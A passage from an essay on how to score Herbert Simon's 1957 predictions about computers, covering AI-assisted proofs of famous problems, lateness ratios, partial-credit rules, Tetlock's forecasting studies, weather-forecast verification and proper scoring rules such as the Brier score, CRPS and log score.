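Sullivan preferred the Robbins problem, which a program solved in October 1996. In the 1930s Herbert Robbins had asked whether all the laws of Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not", follow from three short equations. William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory had a program called EQP search for a derivation, and after about eight days it found one that people could follow and check. The computer clearly did the proving, since McCune chose the problem and the search settings but nobody had a plan for the proof. Sullivan still refused to say that the program had discovered the theorem, because Robbins had already asked the question.

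"Important" is the harder criterion for the Robbins result to meet. The Argonne press release that Sullivan quoted said that the problem had puzzled mathematicians and logicians for more than 60 years, and that some of the great ones had worked on it. This is evidence of difficulty rather than importance, and a laboratory announcing its own success is bound to put it strongly. Little else in mathematics depended on the answer. The computer contributed more to the Robbins result than to the four-colour theorem, but the Robbins result is less important by about as much.

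No such trade-off was necessary in 2026, when AI systems produced proofs for problems of undisputed importance. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven Millennium Prize Problems, and by the summer of 2026 mathematicians had solved only one. On 8 September the AI company OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), with a proof from an unreleased internal system. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The question is whether a smooth flow can break down, so that the equations stop giving a finite answer, and the proof shows that it can. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), the Clay Institute poses the problem in four versions, and OpenAI claimed the two that amount to a disproof of smoothness, in which an outside force drives the fluid.

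The computer's share of this work was much larger than in 1976 or 1996. OpenAI's staff gave the model all six open problems on 1 September without expecting it to solve any of them. As many as 10,000 copies then worked at once for about 88 hours. Port adds in *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*, an Estonian commentary on the prize, that a few mathematicians coordinated the effort but did not contribute mathematical expertise. The question left both answers open, so the system also had to find out which was right. That comes closer to discovery than proving a statement that most experts already believe, although people had written the question.

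Journalists have found it hard to say who deserves the credit. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) credits AI in its headline and "mathematicians at OpenAI" in its summary. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, also had a claim, having worked on closely related problems for nearly a year, partly with OpenAI's own tools. OpenAI said that its researchers and agents had not seen the pair's work before its release, but that it could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models. If it did, the system had some indirect help, but human mathematicians also borrow ideas and still get credit for their theorems.

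Mathematicians told NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that they believed the proof was correct, but their main complaint was that they had learned very little from its 166 dense pages. This is a serious criticism of the result as mathematics, but it doesn't count against Simon, who predicted an important theorem without saying whether people would understand the proof.

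On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Anthropic's model, Claude. According to the Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced" him, in his words, and supplied key steps that he had not yet mastered. The Riemann hypothesis is the more famous of the two problems, but this proof fits Simon's wording less well because a person chose the approach.

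The verification of Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is unusually well documented. Alpöge wrote the proof, which runs to 17 million lines, in Lean, a language that lets software check every step of an argument. People still had to confirm that the statement at the top of the file was really the Riemann Hypothesis. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that volunteers did this within a day. They wrote the hypothesis in a separate file, using only definitions that experts had already vetted, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard had put his confidence at 98 or 99 percent.

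Two other results from the same autumn are not yet good candidates. In October OpenAI announced a proof of the first half of another Millennium problem, on the Yang–Mills equations of particle physics. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists accepted the proof on 10 November. OpenAI had not released the written proof by then, and the second half of the problem remains open. Alpöge and Buckmaster also claimed a stronger Navier–Stokes result, with no outside force on the fluid, but nobody outside their team had checked it when the Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* covered it.

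Even a certified proof can have several dates. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge made his discovery late on 15 November, released it on the 20th and had it certified on the 21st. The Clay Institute takes much longer because its rules require publication and then a two-year wait, during which mathematicians must come to accept the solution. In early December, according to the International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), no journal had published a full readable account, and the institute had not decided whether to award the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, said that "the rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era". A scorer who waits for the prize will get a date of 2028 at the earliest. A two-year delay matters little for a forecast made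 in 1957, but it could easily change the verdict on a five-year forecast.

The possible dates for the theorem prediction span 50 years. The prediction came true in 1976 if a computer's contribution to a human proof is enough, in 1996 if the computer must find the proof itself, and in 2026 if the theorem must also be undoubtedly important. A reasonable central date is 1996, because the Robbins problem was a long-standing open question and the program found the proof, but a mathematician who takes "important" seriously has good grounds for choosing 2026. On the strict reading of "discover", none of these results counts, because people had posed all the problems first.

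### Music and psychology

The music prediction has no natural date because "accepted by critics" describes a gradual change of opinion. Simon did not say how many critics had to agree or how much of the work the computer had to do, though a person who writes the rules and picks the best output has done much of the composing. Critics may also judge a piece differently once they learn that a computer wrote it, so the result could depend on whether they are told. Simon relied on a blind hearing when he counted the prediction as fulfilled before 1967, but he had chosen the listeners himself. Sullivan could not think of a candidate and asked the other members of the list for one. A later scorer could survey published reviews and find the year when most became favourable, but would have to invent nearly every part of that test.

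The prediction about "most theories in psychology" is hard to score because "most" means more than half of a total, and nobody has a list of psychological theories. A scorer could count journal articles, textbook chapters or the number of psychologists who use each theory, and might get a different answer each time. The scorer would also have to decide how much more, if at all, an influential theory counts than an obscure one. The share could also pass one half and later fall back, in which case the prediction would have come true for a while. Sullivan noted that psychology is a diverse field and said only that computer models of thought were influential, which is a much weaker claim. Psychologists took up the approach slowly, even at Carnegie Mellon, so a majority before the late 1970s is very unlikely, but the wording is too vague to determine whether one ever formed.

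### Judging without knowing whose forecast it is

Scorers make these choices after the event, and knowing the outcome affects how they read the words. Someone who admires Simon will notice that Deep Blue beat the best player alive and treat the missing title as a technicality, while someone who thinks AI researchers habitually exaggerate will notice the missing title first. Both can be honest, because the wording allows either reading and each scorer can find good reasons for the one they prefer. Simon himself remembered a music prediction that was easier than the one he had made. Once a machine succeeds, scorers can be just as tempted to read a prediction more strictly. Before 1976 few people would have asked whether "discover" meant finding the statement or finding the proof, and the question became important only when there was a computer proof to accept or reject.

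People's judgment of a result can depend as much on who they think produced it as on the result itself. Ashby praised a geometry proof that Dreyfus belittled, and both believed that a machine had found it. Probably neither would have written so strongly about it if he had known that people had found it.

Judges who don't know whose forecast they are scoring have less reason to be lenient or harsh. An organiser could remove the names from Simon's predictions and mix them with others from the same period, including some by sceptics. The judges would write down what each prediction requires before seeing the candidate events, described as neutrally as possible. For chess, the organiser might write that a contestant who was not eligible for the title beat the titleholder in a six-game match. Mathematicians could rate the importance of the Robbins result and the four-colour theorem from the statements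 alone, with no mention of computers. At least two people should judge each prediction separately, so that the organiser can see how often they disagree.

Hiding the forecasters' names works less well for famous predictions. Most people qualified to judge Simon's chess prediction would recognise it, and any mathematician would recognise the Riemann hypothesis. The method works better for obscure forecasts, or for a large collection in which no single one stands out. It also does not fix vague wording. Two judges who did not know who made the music prediction could still disagree about what "considerable aesthetic value" means, although the organiser would know that their opinions of Simon had not caused the disagreement.

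The table gives the dates for all four predictions, with the lateness ratio counted from November 1957. It leaves out the strictest readings of the chess and theorem predictions, under which neither has come true yet.

| Prediction | Earliest defensible date | Central date | Latest defensible date | Lateness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | May 1997 | May 1997 | December 2006 | About 4, or 4.9 at the latest date |
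| Theorem | 1976 | October 1996 | September to November 2026 | About 1.9, 3.9 or 6.9 |
| Music | Before November 1967, on Simon's own test | None | Still open | Below 1 on Simon's test, otherwise none |
| Psychology | Late 1970s, if at all | None | Still open | At least about 2 |

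## Measuring lateness and giving partial credit

Scorers who agree that the chess prediction came true in May 1997 can still disagree about how wrong it was. One might record only that Simon missed his deadline, and give him 0. Another might count the 29.5 years between the deadline and the fulfilment date. A third might use the lateness ratio, which divides the 39.5 years the prediction took to come true by the ten years Simon allowed, giving 3.95. This ratio is often easier to think of in doublings. Ten years doubled twice is 40, so the prediction was almost exactly two doublings late.

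### Where the measures disagree

The table compares the chess prediction with three invented forecasts.

| Forecast | Predicted wait (years) | Actual wait (years) | Met the deadline? | Years late | Lateness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon on chess | 10 | 39.5 | No | 29.5 | 3.95 |
| A one-year forecast | 1 | 4 | No | 3 | 4 |
| A 50-year forecast | 50 | 79.5 | No | 29.5 | 1.6 |
| A ten-year forecast, missed by a month | 10 | 10.1 | No | 0.1 | 1.01 |

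By the ratio, Simon did about as badly as someone who expected a program in one year and got it in four, but his error in years was ten times as large. It also equaled the error in the 50-year forecast, although that forecaster allowed nearly two-thirds of the time the event took and Simon allowed about a quarter. A scorer who checks only whether each forecast met its deadline would give all four the same score, including the one that missed by a month.

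The best measure depends on what someone needed the forecast for. Suppose a funder in 1957 had set aside money for a chess machine on terms that closed the programme after ten years. A success in 1968 would have been as useless to that funder as one in 1997, so all that matters is whether the machine met the deadline. If the funder had instead promised a team $1 million a year until it succeeded, the overrun would have cost $29.5 million, so the number of years late matters. Long-range planners usually need that number too. A government that stops training translators because it expects machines to replace them will be short of translators for every year the machines are late.

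The ratio is more useful for testing how the forecaster reasoned. People often estimate a wait by dividing the remaining work by the expected speed of progress. If there is twice as much work as they think, the wait will be twice as long as they expected, whether they expected one year or 50. If Simon reasoned this way, a ratio of about 4 means he underestimated the work, overestimated the speed, or both, by a combined factor of about four.

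That argument assumes a steady speed, however, and computing power has grown exponentially. If available computing power doubles every two years and a forecaster underestimates the power a task needs by a factor of 1,000, closing that gap takes about ten doublings. The forecast will then be about 20 years late whether it was for ten years or for 50, so the number of years late measures the size of the mistake and the ratio does not. On the same assumption, being 29.5 years late means underestimating the computing power needed by a factor of about 28,000. Simon would have rejected this reading, since he expected better heuristics to win the title rather than faster machines. A scorer therefore has to know which model a forecaster was using before choosing a measure.

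The ratio is also more sensitive to how the scorer reads the forecast. If the scorer takes Simon's best guess to be seven years and uses that instead of his upper limit of ten, his lateness rises by about 10%, from 29.5 to 32.5 years, but the ratio rises by more than 40%, from 3.95 to 5.6.

Scorers who average ratios over several forecasts should convert them to doublings first. If one event takes four times as long as a forecaster predicted and another takes a quarter as long, the ratios are 4 and 0.25. Their average is above 2, which makes the forecaster seem to habitually expect things too soon. In doublings, the errors are plus two and minus two, which average to zero.

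### A forecast with its own margin of error

Simon gave no margin of error, so nobody can tell how late the chess machine would have had to be before he counted himself wrong. I. J. Good did give one, as a ratio. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), a lecture given at IBM in December 1958 and printed the following June, he estimated that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2". That range of about 13 to 30 years runs from the spring of 1972 to the end of 1988. It allows ten extra years on the late side but fewer than seven on the early side, which is sensible because a waiting time can't fall below zero but can grow without limit.

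Good made two forecasts. He thought it was "odds on" that the brain would arrive within 100 years, by 2058, and he predicted when it would arrive if it came by then. He also gave reasons on both sides. The human cortex has an enormous number of neurons, but he thought electronic parts might be small, cheap and a million times as fast as neurons within ten years.

"Really useful" is no more precise than Simon's "important". But if a scorer accepts the end of 2025 as the fulfilment date, the wait is 67 years and the lateness ratio is 3.35, not much better than Simon's for chess. The scorer can also measure the delay in steps of 1.5, the factor Good used for his range. Multiplying 20 years by 1.5 three times gives 67.5 years, so the brain arrived about three steps late. Good did not say how sure he was of his range, and how surprising the delay is depends on that. Suppose the waiting time follows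 a bell curve on a scale of ratios. If Good thought the range had an even chance of containing the answer, he should have given a wait at least this long a probability of about 2 percent. If he thought the chance was two in three, the probability falls to about 1 in 500.

Wider ranges are safer but less informative. Muehlhauser quotes John McCarthy, the founder of Stanford's AI project, as saying in 1977 that the work would take "five to 500 years" because it needed conceptual breakthroughs. In Good's notation, that is 50 years multiplied or divided by ten. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider was just as cautious in 1960, when he wrote that people and computers might work in partnership for 15 years before machines could do much of the thinking alone, but that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". These may have been honest statements of ignorance, but nobody could prove McCarthy too optimistic until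 2477, so he deserves very little credit for timing if the event happens before then.

Good later changed his dates. In 1962, according to Muehlhauser, he still named 1978. In 1965 he thought it more probable than not that an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than any person at every intellectual activity, would exist before the end of the century. By 1970 he expected it in about 1994, give or take ten years. Between 1962 and 1970, his estimate of the time remaining grew from 16 years to 24, although he also changed his description of the machine. Forecasters should revise their estimates when they learn more, but each dated version needs its own score, because a scorer who keeps only the latest one will always be looking at a forecast that is not yet due.

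### A partial-credit function

Scoring only the deadline throws away the difference between a month and 30 years. Partial credit is one way to keep it. The forecaster gets full credit, 1, for an event that happens on time, and less the later it happens. A simple version multiplies the credit by the same share every time the wait doubles:

credit = *s* ^ (log₂ *R*)

Here *R* is the lateness ratio, log₂ *R* is the number of doublings, and *s* is the share of the credit that survives each doubling. A strict scorer might set *s* at 0.5, so that a forecast twice as late as promised earns a half and one four times as late earns a quarter. A lenient scorer might set it at 0.8. These are the results for the two predictions that have fulfilment dates:

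| Prediction and fulfilment date | Lateness ratio | Strict credit | Lenient credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, May 1997 | 3.95 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| Chess, December 2006 | 4.9 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Theorem, 1976 | 1.9 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| Theorem, October 1996 | 3.9 | 0.26 | 0.65 |
| Theorem, autumn 2026 | 6.9 | 0.14 | 0.54 |

For chess, the choice between the two rates matters far more than the choice between the two dates, even though the dates are more than nine years apart. The scorer could also reduce credit according to how many years late the forecast came true. If credit halves every ten years, Simon gets 0.13 for chess, while the hypothetical one-year forecast that took four years gets 0.81. Under the strict ratio rule, both get about 0.25.

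The differences add up when a scorer averages all four predictions. A scorer who uses the lenient rate and the earliest dates, accepts Simon's blind hearing as proof of the music prediction, and dates the psychology prediction to the late 1970s will give him an average of about 0.8. One who uses the strict rate and the latest dates, and gives nothing for music or psychology, will give him less than 0.1. Both calculations are correct, but the average reflects the scorer's choices more than Simon's forecasting, unless the scorer had a reason for those choices before seeing the results.

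### How forecasters could exploit partial credit

A partial-credit function is not a proper scoring rule, so forecasters can sometimes do better by naming a date they don't believe. Early dates attract more attention than late ones. Suppose a forecaster expects a machine champion in 40 years, and values the publicity from a ten-year forecast at 0.5 and from a 40-year forecast at 0.1, on the same scale as the credit. If the event happens in 40 years, the honest forecast scores 1 plus 0.1, or 1.1. The ten-year forecast scores 0.25 plus 0.5, or 0.75, under the strict rule, but 0.64 plus 0.5, or 1.14, under the lenient rule, which is slightly more than the honest forecast.

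This comparison favors the lenient rule, because the forecaster gets the publicity immediately and the penalty may come decades later. Simon was 41 when he made the chess prediction and 80 when Deep Blue won, and Newell had died in 1992. A forecaster who discounts the distant future at all will need a heavier penalty than the lenient rule provides.

Forecasters can also cheat by setting very late deadlines. If fulfilment before the deadline always earns full credit, someone who said in 1957 that a machine would be chess champion "within 500 years" scores 1 and Simon scores 0.25, though few people would call the vaguer forecast better. A scorer can deal with this by treating every deadline as a best guess and reducing credit for early events in the same way as for late ones. Under the strict rule, the 500-year forecast then gets 0.08 and Simon still gets 0.25. This is harsh on forecasters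 who meant their deadline as an upper limit, so it is better to ask them for a best guess as well.

The most serious loophole is that the rules set no final date for earning credit. A ten-year forecast that has not come true can still earn at least a tenth of full credit for almost 12,800 years under the lenient rule, and for a century even under the strict one. Forecasters lose so little credit for missing a deadline that they are almost as well protected as they would be by the undated optimism that Bellman joked about.

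A cut-off closes the loophole, but only if the scorer chooses it without knowing the outcome. If the rule gives no credit for anything that took more than four times as long as predicted, the limit for the chess prediction is November 1997, and Deep Blue won six months before that. With a limit of three times, the prediction expired in November 1987, before anyone had built Deep Thought. Three and four are equally natural choices, so an admirer and a critic of the prediction could each pick the limit that suits them and defend it as reasonable.

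### Experts who were "off on timing"

Many experts besides Simon have asked for credit after a missed deadline. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied such requests in his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), which draws on forecasting exercises he ran between 1984 and 2003 with 284 experts on political and economic affairs. According to Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, the experts typically rated the likelihood of each of three possible outcomes from 0 to 10. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock said the main finding was serious overconfidence. Events that the experts were 90 percent sure would happen did so only about 70 percent of the time.

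That left experts with many confident forecasts to explain away. In its summary of the book, the investment research site CXO Advisory lists "off on timing" among their defences, along with the close call and bad luck. For example, an expert who had predicted that Quebec would leave Canada by 2000 could use the timing defence and say that Quebec was still going to leave, only later. The expert could also call it a close call, because the separatists very nearly won the 1995 referendum.

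Both defences can be true. Someone who said in 1968 that Simon was wrong only about timing would have been right about chess. But nobody could have checked this in 1968, and people whose forecasts would never come true could have said the same thing. An expert who offers the timing defence is making a new forecast, which needs a new deadline. Simon deserves credit for giving one in 1994 with his figure of 40 years.

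Tetlock also used the experts' defences to test whether his scoring had been unfair. He divided the experts into "foxes", who drew on many ideas and hedged their forecasts, and "hedgehogs", who applied one big idea to everything. Foxes scored better, as Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, and one chapter of Tetlock's book presents the hedgehogs' case against their low scores. They complained, among other things, that he had treated every outcome as a plain yes or no, so his "fuzzy-set" adjustments gave some credit to forecasts that had nearly come true. CXO Advisory concludes from this part of the book that scorers should limit such concessions.

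*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) shows how much adjustments of this kind can change a result. It scored forecasts that experts and well-informed generalists made in 1988 and 1997. Both groups of forecasts estimated the chance that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within five, ten and 25 years, and the 1997 group also covered changes to national borders. The last of the 25-year forecasts came due in 2022. Each score was the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, so lower scores were better. On nuclear weapons, experts averaged 0.034 and generalists 0.057. On borders, experts did no better than generalists, averaging 0.097 against 0.092.

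The researchers then changed some of the outcomes and scored everyone again. One change concerned when India became a nuclear power. India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974 but did not test weapons again and declare itself a nuclear power until 1998, so a forecaster could reasonably complain that it had effectively been one years earlier. Counting India as a declared power by 1993 left the average five-year scores at 0.02 for specialists and 0.03 for the others, unchanged to two decimal places. Counting a disputed border change between China and India as real worsened both groups' 25-year scores about equally, from 0.15 to 0.17.

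To test close calls, they also asked colleagues which alternative histories since 1997 were at least moderately plausible, and found only one, an Iran with nuclear weapons. Scoring the forecasts as if Iran had acquired them by 2022 slightly increased the specialists' lead, from 0.40 to 0.43 on a standard measure that divides the gap between two groups by its typical variation. Adding Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya as nuclear powers, a much bigger change to history, made everyone's scores much worse but reduced the lead only to 0.36.

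Forecasts of nuclear war behaved differently. In 1997 the proliferation specialists gave war a 5 percent chance within ten years, while the others gave it 13 percent. No war came, and over the 10- and 25-year questions the specialists scored better, with 0.01 against 0.06. If there had been a nuclear war before 2007, the others would have scored better, with 0.73 against 0.85. So a scorer who gives generous credit for wars that nearly happened could rank the more accurate forecasters lower.

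The samples are small, with proliferation specialists making up only four of the 13 forecasters in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997. The researchers also chose which outcomes to change after they knew what had happened. Still, they applied each change to every forecaster, whether it helped or hurt. They also considered histories in which Pakistan, India and North Korea had not gone nuclear, though none seemed plausible enough to use. Forecasters defending themselves rarely look for cases in which they were nearly wrong. Someone who gives Simon credit because programs were improving in the 1980s should be equally ready to take some away because Deep Blue won its match by a single point.

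The study's questions also offer a way to credit late events without a special scoring function, because they cover several periods. North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. A forecaster who considered this very likely in 1988 lost points on the five-year and ten-year questions but gained points on the 25-year question. If Operations Research had asked Simon for his probability of a machine champion within ten, 20 and 40 years, he could have scored badly on the first two and well on the last. He would also have had to decide in 1957, rather than afterwards, how sure he was about the longer periods.

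### Misplaced storms

Meteorologists face the same problem with location. Suppose a forecaster predicts a thunderstorm over one town and it breaks over a town 20 kilometres away. If a scorer checks each town separately, the forecaster has made two mistakes, a false alarm in the first town and a missed storm in the second. A colleague who predicted no storm anywhere has made only one. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. It rewards forecasts that leave out storms, although most people would rather know that one was in the area.

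Date forecasts can suffer a double penalty too. Suppose a scorer treats Simon as having named 1967 and checks, for each year, whether a machine became chess champion. Simon is wrong twice, because no machine became champion in 1967 and one did in 1997. Someone who had said "never" is wrong only about 1997.

The scorer can avoid this by asking whether a machine had become champion *by* each date. Simon's forecast was then wrong from November 1967 until May 1997, when it became right and "never" became wrong. The two forecasts reach the same total of 29.5 wrong years in November 2026, and after that "never" has the larger total, by a margin that grows every year. This is a fairer comparison, but the winner depends on when the scorer stops counting, so the scorer must choose the final date in advance.

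Meteorologists have developed a more general solution for storms, called neighbourhood verification. They compare how much of the area around each spot had a storm in the forecast and in reality, rather than checking whether the forecast was right at that exact spot. For example, in a row of ten squares, each ten kilometres wide, a storm might be forecast in square 4 but occur in square 6. For every square, the scorer takes a window of squares centred on it and calculates what share of them had a storm in the forecast and what share had one in the observations. A common formula, the fractions skill score, turns the differences between these shares into a number from 0, for no agreement, to 1, for a perfect match.

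When the window is a single square, the misplaced forecast and the forecast of no storm both score 0. The misplaced forecast scores 0.33 when the window is three squares wide and 0.6 when it is five, while the forecast of no storm scores 0 at every width. The method therefore gives forecasters credit for knowing that a storm was coming, and more credit for greater precision.

Meteorologists can set the width of the window to suit the forecast's purpose. Someone responsible for flood warnings might choose a window the size of a river basin, because rain anywhere in the basin drains into the same river. The organiser of an outdoor concert needs a much smaller one. Either can choose the width before seeing any forecasts and apply it to every forecaster. Scorers can also publish results for several widths to show readers how much of a forecaster's success depends on the width.

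The same approach works for dates. A scorer could report whether each prediction came true within the stated time, within twice that time and within four times that time. For Simon's chess prediction the answers are no, no and yes, which is more informative than a single score of 0.25 or 0.64. However, weather forecasters can test a tolerance on thousands of storms to find out whether it separates good forecasters from bad ones, whereas Simon made four predictions about computers and had to wait decades for the results.

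### Conditions for fair partial credit

Partial credit for late forecasts can be fair if the scorer fixes the tolerance beforehand, applies it to everyone, and sets a date after which a forecast earns nothing. Each of these conditions is easy to check. For the first, a document written before the outcome should give the decay rate or the width of the window. The forecaster is the best person to write it, as Good did when he gave his factor of 1.5. Rival experts can also agree on it, which is similar to Tetlock and colleagues' recommendation that opposing schools negotiate their bets in advance, because afterwards each side has enough excuses to force a draw.

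A scorer can check the second condition by comparing an optimist and a pessimist whose forecasts missed by the same factor. If the optimist gets 0.64 for an event that took four times as long as predicted, the pessimist should also get 0.64 for an event that took a quarter of the predicted time, because both were off by a factor of four, or two doublings. A scorer who calls the first "basically right" and the second "completely wrong" is scoring the forecasters' attitudes. The third condition is met when the scorer can name the day on which an unfulfilled forecast fails. Good's 100-year forecast meets it, since his claim that an artificial brain was more likely than not will have failed if none exists by the end of 2058.

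Simon set no tolerance in 1957, and anyone who chooses one now knows how it will affect Simon's score. The nearest thing to an independent choice is Good's factor of 1.5, which he picked for a different forecast 13 months after Simon's talk, without knowing how any of these forecasts would turn out. That factor would extend Simon's deadline from ten years to 15, or November 1972. The four-colour proof came more than three years after that, and Deep Blue's victory more than 24. Only the music prediction could still earn credit, and only if the scorer accepts Simon's own test, by which it came true within the original ten years.

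## Scoring the probabilities a prediction implies

By measuring how much probability a forecast gave to what happened, a scorer can avoid choosing a tolerance for lateness in hindsight. Simon stated no probabilities, so the scorer has to assign them. Standard formulas then give the score, with no separate allowance for being nearly right.

Four forecasts of a machine chess champion, all dated November 1957, will serve as an example. Two are readings of Simon's "within ten years", which one scorer might take to mean that he was 90 percent sure and another might take to mean 50 percent. The other two come from invented forecasters. An agnostic is sure that a machine will become champion eventually but has little idea when, and gives a 50 percent chance that it will happen within 50 years. A sceptic gives a 5 percent chance that it will ever happen, but agrees with the agnostic about the timing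 if it does.

A probability for 1967 alone is not enough, because the scorer also needs to know what each forecast implied about 1997. The simplest way to fill in the other years is an exponential distribution, which assumes that as long as no machine has succeeded, the chance of success in the coming year stays the same. The probability of still waiting after *t* years is then

*S*(*t*) = e^(−*λt*)

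where *λ* is the yearly rate. For Simon at 90 percent, the probability of still waiting after ten years is 0.1, so *λ* is ln 10 divided by 10, or 0.230. The same calculation gives 0.0693 for Simon at 50 percent and 0.0139 for the agnostic. The sceptic's probability of still waiting is 0.95 plus 0.05 times the agnostic's, so it never falls below 0.95.

| Forecast | Chance of a machine champion by November 1967 | By November 1997 |
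|---|---|---|
| Simon at 90% | 90% | 99.99% |
| Simon at 50% | 50% | 94% |
| Agnostic | 13% | 43% |
| Sceptic | 0.6% | 2% |

### Three scoring rules

The squared-gap rule already applied to Simon's chess prediction is the Brier score. For a stated probability *p* and an outcome *y* of 1 or 0, the formula is

Brier score = (*p* − *y*)²

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau complained in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) that scoring systems tempted forecasters into "playing the system", since it is often easier to work out how a forecast will affect the score than to analyse the weather. He tried his own formula on ten actual forecasts of rain, which scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecast of 30 percent every time would have scored 0.42. Brier added the errors for rain and for no rain, so his scale ran from 0 to 2. The version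 above counts only one of these errors and runs from 0 to 1.

If the question is whether a machine would be champion by November 1967, Simon scores 0.81 at 90 percent and 0.25 at 50 percent, while the agnostic scores 0.017 and the sceptic almost exactly 0. A scorer could equally well ask about November 1997, by which time Deep Blue had won. Simon then scores almost exactly 0 at 90 percent and 0.004 at 50 percent, while the agnostic scores 0.33 and the sceptic 0.96. The same forecasts now rank in the reverse order.

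The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, deals with this by using every possible deadline at once. If *F*(*s*) is the probability the forecast gave to the event happening within *s* years, and the event happened after *t* years, then

CRPS = ∫₀^*t* *F*(*s*)² d*s* + ∫_*t*^∞ (1 − *F*(*s*))² d*s*

The integral before *t* penalises the forecaster for expecting the event too soon, and the integral after *t* for expecting it too late. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) describes the CRPS as the integral of the Brier scores for all thresholds. The score is in the same units as the quantity forecast, here years. If a forecaster names a single date with certainty, the score is the number of years between that date and the event, so a forecast of "November 1967" alone would score 29.5. The CRPS therefore extends the count of years late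 to forecasts that spread their probability over many dates.

The logarithmic score uses only the probability of the outcome that occurred:

log score = ln(probability given to what happened)

With natural logarithms, certainty in the right outcome scores 0 and everything else is negative, so scores nearer to 0 are better. Each halving of the probability lowers the score by 0.69. When the outcome is an exact date, the scorer uses the probability density on that date, which is roughly the probability the forecaster gave to the year around it. I. J. Good, who later predicted an artificial brain within 20 years, proposed this rule in 1952. According to Waghmare and Ziegel's *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), the forecasting site Metaculus scores its users with this rule, while another site, Good Judgment Open, uses the Brier score.

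The log score has no lower limit. If Simon meant his prediction as a certainty, he gave zero probability to a wait of more than ten years, and his score in November 1967 was minus infinity, which no later success could have offset. A forecaster in 1957 who ruled out a machine champion would also have scored minus infinity in May 1997. Forecasters who use the log score therefore have to give some probability to every possible outcome, and so does a scorer who imputes probabilities to them.

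### Why honesty pays

The proof that the Brier score is proper, so that forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe, takes two lines. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability *q*, but states *p*. By the forecaster's own lights, there is a probability *q* that the event will happen and the penalty will be (1 − *p*)², and a probability 1 − *q* that it will not and the penalty will be *p*². The expected penalty is

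*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The forecaster can't change *q*(1 − *q*), which comes from the uncertainty of the event and doesn't depend on *p*. The other term, (*p* − *q*)², is the penalty added by misreporting, and it is zero only when *p* equals *q*. If Simon believed 60 percent but said 90 percent to impress his audience, he should have expected a penalty of 0.33 instead of 0.24. The CRPS adds up Brier scores for different deadlines. Reporting honest probabilities gives the best expected score at each deadline, so it also gives the best expected total.

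The log score works the same way. The forecaster's expected score is *q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*). As *p* rises, this changes at the rate *q*/*p* − (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is below *q* and negative when *p* is above *q*, so the expected score is highest when the forecaster is honest and reports *p* = *q*.

A rule can look sensible and still fail this test. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) gives the example of the absolute score, which uses the gap between *p* and *y* without squaring it. The expected penalty is then *q* + *p*(1 − 2*q*). When *q* is above one half, this falls as *p* rises, so someone who believes 60 percent does best by claiming 100 percent. Under that rule, a forecaster in 1957 who was mildly confident that a machine would be champion within ten years would have had reason to call it certain.

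Waghmare and Ziegel credit John McCarthy with the first clear statement of propriety, in 1956. In 1977 he forecast that AI would take "five to 500 years". So two of the people who forecast when AI would arrive had also helped work out how to score forecasts.

All proper scoring rules give the best average score to a forecast with the correct probabilities, but they can disagree about which of two wrong forecasts is worse. Real forecasters are all somewhat wrong, so the choice of rule still matters. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Du, 2020) compares two forecasters who have the right central value but the wrong spread, one too wide and the other too narrow by the same factor. On average, the wide forecast does better on the log score and the narrow, overconfident one does better on the CRPS.

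### Scoring while the event is still pending

In November 1967, people knew only that the wait for a machine champion would be longer than ten years. Statisticians have the same problem in medical trials when a patient is still alive at the end of the study. They call such an observation censored, and the same term applies to a forecast scored before its event has happened.

If the event has not happened yet, a forecast's log score is the log of the probability it gave to waiting at least this long. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, explain this as removing from the forecast the same detail that is missing from the facts. A scorer in 1967 could not know whether the event would come in 1975, in 1997 or never, so the scorer groups these outcomes as "not yet" and uses the total probability the forecast gave them. Simon's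 forecast at 90 percent gave them 0.1, for a score of ln 0.1, or −2.30. At 50 percent it gave them 0.5, which scores −0.69. The agnostic gave them 0.871, for a score of −0.14, and the sceptic 0.994, for −0.01.

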